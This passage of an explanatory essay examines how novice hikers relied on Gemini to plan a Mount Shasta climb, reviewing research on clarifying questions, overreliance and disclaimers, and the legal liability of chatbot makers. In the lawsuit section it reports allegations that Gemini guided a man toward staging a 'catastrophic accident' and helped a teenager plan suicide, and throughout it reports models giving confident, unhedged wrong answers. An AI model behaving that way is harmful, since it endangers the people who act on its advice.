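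Users were barely better than chance at picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

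The problem of missing facts applies well to planning a climb. Just as patients often don't know which symptom matters, a novice climber may not know that the height of the camp matters. Climbers may even be worse off, because the participants had a written sheet with all the facts, while the three hikers had nowhere to look up their own pace on scree at 13,000 feet.

The control group's advantage applies less well to the hikers. A hiker who searched for the climbing time would have found official figures close to the novice party's, but might also have found the noon turnaround time. Users of a packing list also have less to misread because they don't have to choose between rival diagnoses, but they can pack a wrong quantity exactly as listed.

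Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now badly out of date. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but doubted that users would benefit as much. Their data give some support to that doubt, since a model could score above 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20%. A newer model that asked better questions could still close much of the gap.

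### How much water for Mount Shasta?

A question is underspecified if it leaves out something the answer depends on. "How much water do I need for Mount Shasta?" looks complete, but the answer is a product of two numbers that the question doesn't contain:

water = litres per hour × (hours up + hours down + spare hours)

The table adds one fact at a time for one person climbing Clear Creek from the novice party's camp. It uses the same two drinking rates as the earlier estimates, the higher one for hot conditions.

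| Fact added to the question | Hours | Litres per hour | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: eight hours up, four and a half down | 12.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 litres |
| Season: late August, hot, no snow to melt | 12.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 litres |
| Experience: novices, so the slow end of the guides' range | 15 | 0.5 | 7.5 litres |
| Pace: 360 feet an hour, so 16 hours up and five down | 21 | 0.5 | 10.5 litres |
| Reserve: four spare hours | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 litres |

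The first answer is reasonable, but the last is five times as large and too heavy to carry, so the best reply to the complete question is to suggest changing the plan. With a noon turnaround, a party moving at the hikers' pace would be out for about 14 hours. Each person would need seven litres of water, plus any reserve, which is heavy but possible to carry.

A chatbot could infer the season from the date. Pace is much harder to determine, because novices don't know theirs. The chatbot would have to ask for something they do know, such as the biggest climb they have done and how long it took.

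### Whether models ask

Models often don't ask for information missing from a question. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions. Each question came in a complete version and a version without its subject, so that a question about the chief Geronimo became one about "this chief". The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0% on incomplete questions, compared with 39.1% on complete ones. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

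A third is probably too high an estimate for the water question, because "this chief" obviously leaves something out, while the question about Mount Shasta seems complete. On the other hand, the researchers had told the models to be concise and used the lowest reasoning settings available, which may have discouraged questions. They didn't test Gemini, but they did test two models from Gemma, Google's open-weight family, which asked about as often as the others.

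A model may not ask for missing information even when it can detect the gap. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most of the models could identify 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when the prompt asked them to judge ambiguity. When the prompt contained only the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so about 5% of the time.

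Questions to the user were even rarer when the researchers supplied relevant Wikipedia passages. That is a bad sign for chatbots that search the web, because a page listing "8 to 10 hours" gives the model a figure it can use in its answer. Newer models may partly explain the rise from 5% to a third, but the two sets of questions differ too much to measure progress.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that it wasn't enough for the user or developer to tell a model to ask questions before answering. Models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information, so the researchers developed a training method that rewards useful questions at the right time.

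A chatbot may ask a good clarifying question and still give a poor answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector for incomplete requests and tested it with a simulated user who answered the model's questions. The detector worked fairly well, but it didn't reliably improve results across four models. The researchers concluded that most of the remaining problem was how models used the clarification. For example, a hiker could tell a chatbot that the party is slow and still get a packing list meant for a fast party.

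### When questions make people check less

Clarifying questions also affect the person who answers them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each participant saw one correct answer and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week.

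| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and more willing to accept what it said next, whether or not it was correct. They accepted 60% of errors on subjects the assistant had asked about and 43% of other errors. The equivalent for a climb would be a chatbot that asks which snacks the party prefers and then recommends too few.

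Chatbots could still be right to ask questions, because good questions should reduce the number of faulty answers, which the experiment kept fixed. If users accept 39% of faulty answers without questions and 52% with them, questions would have to prevent at least a quarter of the faulty answers to avoid increasing the number accepted. For example, if an assistant gave 40 faulty answers in 100 without asking, users would accept about 16, and with questions it could give up to 30 before they accepted more. Asking would probably prevent enough faulty answers to the water question, where each missing fact can add litres, if the model used the replies properly.

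The experiment had low stakes, and its questions were about taste rather than facts such as pace. People planning a dangerous climb might check more carefully. But 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often checked details themselves when using AI, and many still missed errors they could have found by rereading the requirements on the same screen.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Overreliance means acting on a system's wrong or incomplete answer when a check would have revealed the problem. People do this partly because a chatbot's wording gives little sign of which answers are weak.

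In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 participants could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each participant read the model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities for its answers, which users don't normally see. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

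Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. That matters for packing lists, which tend to be long. Sadi and colleagues also found that models' answers to medical questions were about 45% longer when the user stated an identity, such as patient or physician. If both effects hold for hikers, a party that introduces itself as three beginners might get a longer answer and trust it more, even if the recommended amount of water is the same.

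People were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, though, presumably because they had no better answer to use instead. A hiker who doubts a chatbot, by contrast, can call the ranger station.

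The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are obsolete. Current ones make fewer mistakes, but their wording may not have improved as much. In the 2026 tests by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged only slightly more often when they had guessed at a subject missing from the question than when they had got a complete question wrong.

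### Warnings

Google warns users that Gemini can make errors, and experiments give modest support for such warnings. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer difficult questions, see advice from GPT-4o and then answer again. The advice was deliberately a mix of good and bad. Some participants saw it with a disclaimer that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Others saw uncertain words highlighted in red, or an explanation that did not give the answer.

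On logical reasoning questions, the disclaimer helped people follow good advice and reject bad advice. The other two measures mostly made people rely less on the advice, whether good or bad. In the second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, none of the measures reliably helped people tell good advice from bad.

The jar is the better comparison for a packing list, because the user has a rough idea of the quantity but no easy way to check it. People's estimates were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. If they had always kept whichever estimate was closer, their own or the model's, the error would have been 29.0%. The advice contained useful information, but they couldn't tell when to use it. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly.

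The experiment took most participants about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues noted that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen its standard warning many times.

More elaborate warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked.

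There is weaker evidence that some people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a study by a school student, surveyed 52 people, one of whom wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more trustworthy. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. But people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, which suggests that many didn't understand the question.

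None of these experiments tested a warning that climbers can check on the way up, which would have been the most useful kind on Clear Creek. A chatbot that recommends supplies could also give the elevation the party should reach by 6 a.m. and warn that their water won't last if they are still below it. That warning would be harder to ignore than a general reminder to verify the advice, and climbers could still use it after their phone died.

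### Trip planning by newer models

Models have become much better at planning ordinary trips. In 2024 a GPT-4 Turbo agent produced acceptable plans for 0.6% of the trips in the TravelPlanner benchmark. Scores on newer tests are far higher, though they aren't directly comparable because the tests are different.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 800 requests for trips with flights, hotels, cars and attractions, all drawn from an invented database. GPT-5.6 satisfied every requirement on 46.2% of the 533 possible trips, while the median model did so on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 also correctly explained the problem in 97.0% of the impossible trips, such as those with too small a budget.

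GPT-5.6 was weakest at meeting needs that the traveller hadn't spelled out. A request might mention children or a disabled traveller without listing the facilities they would need. The model fell short on 53.7% of trips with such needs, while its next-worst failure rate was 13.3%, for journeys that didn't fit into the day. Similarly, anyone advising "three novices" has to infer that they need a slow pace, an early turnaround and a large reserve.

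Qi and colleagues didn't test Gemini, but other researchers have tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models available in the Gemini app when the novice party climbed. *PlanningBench* (2026), a test of planning in general, reports that the model met 88% of individual requirements on average but met all of them in only 53% of tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 92% and 63%. A plan that gets most things right is fine for a weekend in a city, but on a dry mountain the mistake could be about water.

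*Trip+* (2026) tests longer conversations about travel. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at preserving what the user had wanted earlier, but the models still made mistakes about when to plan, when to ask and when to report that a trip was impossible.

These scores are probably too low for the best models of late 2026, though it is hard to say by how much. Developers have released stronger models since the tests. *TravelEval* (2026) found that GPT-5 was only slightly better than GPT-4o on some measures of travel planning, and concluded that newer models alone wouldn't solve the problem. That looks a little too pessimistic given GPT-5.6's large lead in TREK, where the next-best model scored 17.1%. Models may improve more slowly at meeting unstated needs, because even a perfect planner can't account for a pace that the user hasn't mentioned.

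### Tests of outdoor advice

No published, controlled test appears to have measured how well chatbots estimate climbing times or the food and water needed for a climb. The closest is an informal trial in Wilderness' *Can AI help to plan tramping trips?* (2025). Chris Williams, a writer for the New Zealand magazine, asked ChatGPT to plan two day hikes in Canterbury. He thought its advice on food and water, including two litres to drink, was "on the money". The clothing list was mostly sensible, although it didn't warn against cotton.

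Two litres of water may be right for a day hike in a New Zealand winter, but for Clear Creek it is the bottom of the guides' range. The weather advice was worse, because ChatGPT gave Williams a forecast for the city of Christchurch instead of the mountains. It also left out an easier track to one of the huts. Williams is an experienced hiker and noticed what was missing, but a novice might not have.

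ExplorersWeb's *When ChatGPT Plans Your Trek* describes two inexperienced trekkers in Kyrgyzstan who had followed AI advice and carried packs of 25 to 30 kilograms, with only five kilograms of food between them for nine days. That is under 280 grams each per day, or about 1,400 calories even if the food was fairly rich in calories. The explorer Mikael Strandberg, who told their story, later tried planning a route with ChatGPT and called the result "just rubbish". The rations closely resemble the complaint about Gemini, but nobody has published the trekkers' conversation with the AI either.

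Research on related subjects is more encouraging, though it doesn't cover times and quantities. *Lessons from A Large Language Model-based Outdoor Trail Recommendation Chatbot* (Mathew and He, 2025) describes a chatbot that looks up trails in Connecticut and reports that its recommendations were accurate. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (2025), West, Edwards and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet descriptions of five emergencies, including frostbite and a lightning strike. Both models identified every emergency and judged its urgency correctly. But the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, and the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues showed how much can go wrong when ordinary users describe the problem.

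Conventional formulas show roughly how accurate a hiking time estimate can be. *Improved prediction of hiking speeds using a data driven approach* (2023) reports that a new model and several existing formulas were off by an average of 13.5% to 15.5% on complete routes. Over a day of twelve and a half hours, that is an error of just under two hours, in which a hiker would drink about a litre of water at the higher drinking rate.

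One of those formulas, Naismith's rule, allows an hour for every three miles and another for every 2,000 feet of climbing. It gives about four and a half hours from the novice party's camp to the summit, roughly half of what local guides allow, because it doesn't account for thin air or loose scree. A chatbot that relied on the rule would have given a less accurate time than the eight-hour estimate.

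A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could ask current models about Clear Creek many times, with and without details of the season and the party's experience and pace, and compare the answers with the times of real parties, including those that turned back. They could then ask novices to plan the same climb with the models in their own words, and record what each would pack. The second part would probably reveal more, because it would capture the effect of details the novices forgot to mention.

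## Who is legally responsible for bad advice

Nobody has reported a lawsuit by the three hikers against Google. They still have time to sue, because California generally allows two years for personal injury claims. On the known facts, they would probably lose or win very little. But no American court appears to have finally ruled on whether a chatbot company must pay when someone follows the chatbot's practical advice and gets hurt, and the older cases about books and maps are only partly comparable.

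### Google's terms and warnings

Google's current US terms of service took effect on 30 July 2026, a month before the climb. Google (2026) offers its services "as is", with no promise that they are accurate or reliable, and tells users not to rely on them for medical, legal, financial or "other professional advice". Mountain guides are professionals, so the last phrase arguably covers advice on planning a climb, though few hikers would read it that way.

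The terms limit Google's total liability to $200 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The limit covers negligence but not gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and it applies only as far as the law allows. California law governs any dispute.

Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual. It also tells users that they are responsible for how they use code from Gemini and should double-check what Gemini writes about people. The page gives no similar instruction about routes, food or water.

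Experiments suggest that permanent disclaimers change people's behaviour only slightly, but a warning can help a company in court because its lawyers can argue that the user knew the risk.

The terms bind the people who use the service. If only one of the hikers typed the questions, the other two could argue that they never agreed to the $200 limit. Google could reply that it never gave those two any advice.

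### The mushroom book

In early January 1988, Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng picked death cap mushrooms by mistake near Inverness, north of San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Both needed liver transplants. They had trusted a reference book, *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and sued its American publisher.

The publisher won *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Judge Sneed wrote the decision for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He rejected strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. He held that this rule applies to tangible things, not to the ideas in a book. He also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. Putnam had neither written nor edited this one; it had bought finished copies from a British company.

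Winter and Zheng's best argument compared the guide to wild mushrooms to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. Both describe natural features, and people use both in dangerous activities. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might belong in the same category as charts and compasses.

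That remark is useful to the hikers. A program that calculates litres of water from a route and party size is fairly close to a compass, while one that writes a few paragraphs about mountain weather is closer to a book. Gemini can do both in the same answer, so a court could reasonably treat it as either.

The plaintiffs also wanted the publisher to print a warning that readers couldn't fully rely on the book. Sneed rejected this because the publisher would have had to check the text to know what to warn about. That reasoning is less helpful to Google, which trains and tests Gemini itself and already knows that it makes mistakes.

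The court in *Winter* did not decide whether the book's two authors would have been liable, and Gemini's role is more like an author's than a publisher's. It was also a federal court applying California law, so California's own courts are free to disagree with it.

### The walking directions

In January 2010, Lauren Rosenberg got walking directions across Park City, Utah, from Google Maps on her phone. She ended up on a busy road without sidewalks, where a car hit her. She sued the driver and Google for more than $100,000 (Foy, 2010, *Woman sues Google over Utah walking directions*).

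In May 2011, a Utah trial court dismissed an injured pedestrian's claim against Google over its directions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* reprints much of the decision. The judge agreed that someone following the directions could foreseeably get hurt. But he thought an injury unlikely unless the pedestrian was careless, and he didn't want to weaken pedestrians' duty to look out for cars. He also thought that checking every route for safety would be a heavy burden on a very useful service. *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* (Balasubramani, 2011) quotes the court's list of things Google might have to warn about, including drunk drivers, dangerous wildlife and poor lighting.

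Rosenberg argued that Google had advised her individually and so wasn't a publisher. The judge disagreed because anyone who entered the same starting point and destination would get the same directions.

This part of the decision fits Gemini badly because the chatbot's answers vary from one conversation to the next. The hikers could fairly say that nobody else received their packing list.

But they shouldn't expect to win on that point alone. Rosenberg also argued that Google was the author of the directions, and the judge replied that courts had protected authors for much the same reasons they protected publishers. Balasubramani thought that a company selling a GPS service might fare worse than Google did, since its customers pay and it arguably deals with them individually. If he is right, a hiker with a paid Gemini subscription would have a somewhat better case than one using the free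 version. The judge's decision came from a trial court in another state, so California judges don't have to follow it.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

The most useful ruling for the hikers is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go forward, including claims against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying technology for the app.

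Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for complaints about the ideas in the conversations. She also found that a company that releases an app with foreseeable risks can owe a duty to reduce them. She was not prepared to hold, "at this stage", that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

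The ruling has limited weight because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the case settled before a trial could test them. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* harshly criticises Conway's reasoning on free speech and suggests that defence lawyers would read the phrase "at this stage" as an invitation to try again.

Under Conway's approach, the hikers would need to describe their complaint as one about design. A claim that Gemini recommended too little water would be about content, so they would instead have to argue that Google built a planning tool that recommends quantities without asking how fast the party climbs. Judges may be wary of such arguments, because a lawyer can redescribe almost any wrong answer as a design flaw.

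The pending case closest to the hikers' situation is from July 2026, when a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Like the hikers, he was an adult who asked practical questions and acted on the answers, but his injury was far worse than theirs. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. That claim doesn't fit the hikers' situation, because telling a friend what to pack for a mountain doesn't require a licence.

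Other suits, involving suicide or violence, have very different facts but raise some of the same legal questions. Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, alleging that Gemini had guided Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. Google would probably defend the packing list similarly, by pointing to its warnings.

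A case filed on 4 November 2026 should test whether Gemini is a product. The family of a 13-year-old girl alleges that Gemini helped her plan her suicide. *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The case is now in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

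Another case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, could help settle whether the First Amendment shields AI companies from such suits. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a widow's suit, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company.

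In July 2026, Google lost a bid to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck about false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling helps the hikers only a little, because Starbuck sued for defamation, which has its own rules.

### California's new AI law

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against those who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Google therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that Gemini was an independent adviser whose answers the company didn't choose.

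AB 316 would probably change little in the hikers' case. It doesn't create a duty or make a company pay for every wrong answer, and it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Google would probably argue that the missed turnaround was to blame, rather than Gemini.

Section 230, a federal law, could matter more because it protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided. Google could argue that Gemini was passing on climbing times from other websites. The hikers would answer that Gemini wrote the packing list itself. Their argument seems stronger, but the courts haven't settled how the law applies to chatbots.

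### Duty

To win a negligence claim, the hikers would have to prove that Google owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm for which a court can award money.

California's default rule favors the hikers. Section 1714 of the state's Civil Code requires everyone to use ordinary care to avoid injuring others. Courts make exceptions for policy reasons, using factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) such as how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would place on the defendant.

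The hikers' best argument is that Google differs from the publisher in *Winter*. Putnam sold everyone the same book and did not contribute to its contents. Google built the system that generated an answer for this particular party, and could have designed it to include a turnaround time or questions about experience. It can also correct a common mistake for every later user. The California Supreme Court has allowed claims over careless false information before. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), it held that school districts could be liable for misleadingly good references about a man who later assaulted a pupil.

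People ask Gemini about all kinds of dangerous activities, from felling trees to eating wild mushrooms. Google's best argument is that a duty to get each answer right could push the company to refuse all these questions, and many users would then plan with something worse. Google could add that the hikers had read or could have read its warnings, and that, as adults, they decided for themselves whether to keep walking.

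The hikers' control over the decision is a strong argument, but it mostly concerns causation and shared fault. It doesn't explain why a company should owe no duty of care. A court could well find a duty, at least a narrow one to take reasonable care over foreseeable physical dangers.

Google would have one more defence at this step. Under *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), people who take part in a sport generally can't sue over its inherent risks, but they can sue someone who increased them. Falling on loose rock is an inherent risk of climbing Mount Shasta, so the hikers would have to argue that bad planning advice increased that risk. Courts haven't decided whether the rule covers a chatbot company.

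### Breach

To prove a breach, the hikers would have to show that Google took less care than a reasonable company would have, not only that Gemini gave a wrong answer. There is very little public evidence that Google fell short of that standard.

The hikers would need the transcript, which they could probably get through a lawsuit if the conversation still exists, but it could easily hurt their case. If Gemini's figures matched those that officials and local guides publish, a jury would be unlikely to find Google careless. Their case would be much stronger if they had told Gemini they were beginners and it had still given them no reserve and no turnaround time.

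The strongest evidence would come from inside Google. If its own tests had found that Gemini regularly underestimates the supplies novices need, and that a cheap change would fix the problem, a jury could find that the company was careless not to make it. Nobody has published such tests.

### Causation

California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and normally also whether the harm would have happened without it. The harm in a lawsuit would mainly be the injured knee rather than the rescue, and the hikers' shortage of supplies does little to explain a fall in the dark.

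The time estimate gives the hikers a stronger argument about causation, since it probably contributed to their late descent. Google would say that the men broke the causal link when they chose to carry on in the afternoon. The hikers could answer that a later bad decision doesn't excuse an earlier careless act if the decision was foreseeable, and it is very foreseeable that tired novices will push on for a summit.

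Even so, the hikers would have to persuade a jury that a more careful answer would have turned them around in time, when they had ignored a group of climbers who told them to go down. Balasubramani thought Rosenberg would also have faced a serious causation problem, even though she was hit on the road Google had told her to take.

### Damages and the hikers' own fault

FOX 11 Los Angeles reported that all three men returned safely. The man with the injured knee could claim for medical bills, lost earnings and pain. The other two had a cold, thirsty night but no reported injury, so they would probably win little or nothing in a negligence case.

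Carelessness by the hikers would reduce any award but not eliminate it, under the rule California has followed since *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). The men's share of the blame would be large. Peterson reports that they admitted their poor planning came partly from relying on Gemini. That admission helps to prove that they followed its advice, but Google's lawyers would use the men's remark about their own critical thinking as evidence of carelessness.

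Suppose the damages for the knee injury were $20,000 and a jury put 80% of the fault on the injured man and 20% on Google. He would receive $4,000. If a court enforced the liability limit in Google's terms, he would receive $200, or $240 if he had paid $20 a month for the service over the previous year.

A court might not enforce a waiver of liability for a chatbot's advice. California courts often enforce waivers of negligence claims for risky recreation, but under *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) they reject waivers for some services that the public needs, such as hospital care. They haven't decided which rule applies to chatbots.

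Hiring an expert on language models to testify would cost far more than either sum, so few lawyers would take the case. But if one of the men had died in the canyon, as a climber did after a night out on the same route in August 2025, his family could have sued for a very large sum, and a lawyer would have had good reason to argue all of these open questions.
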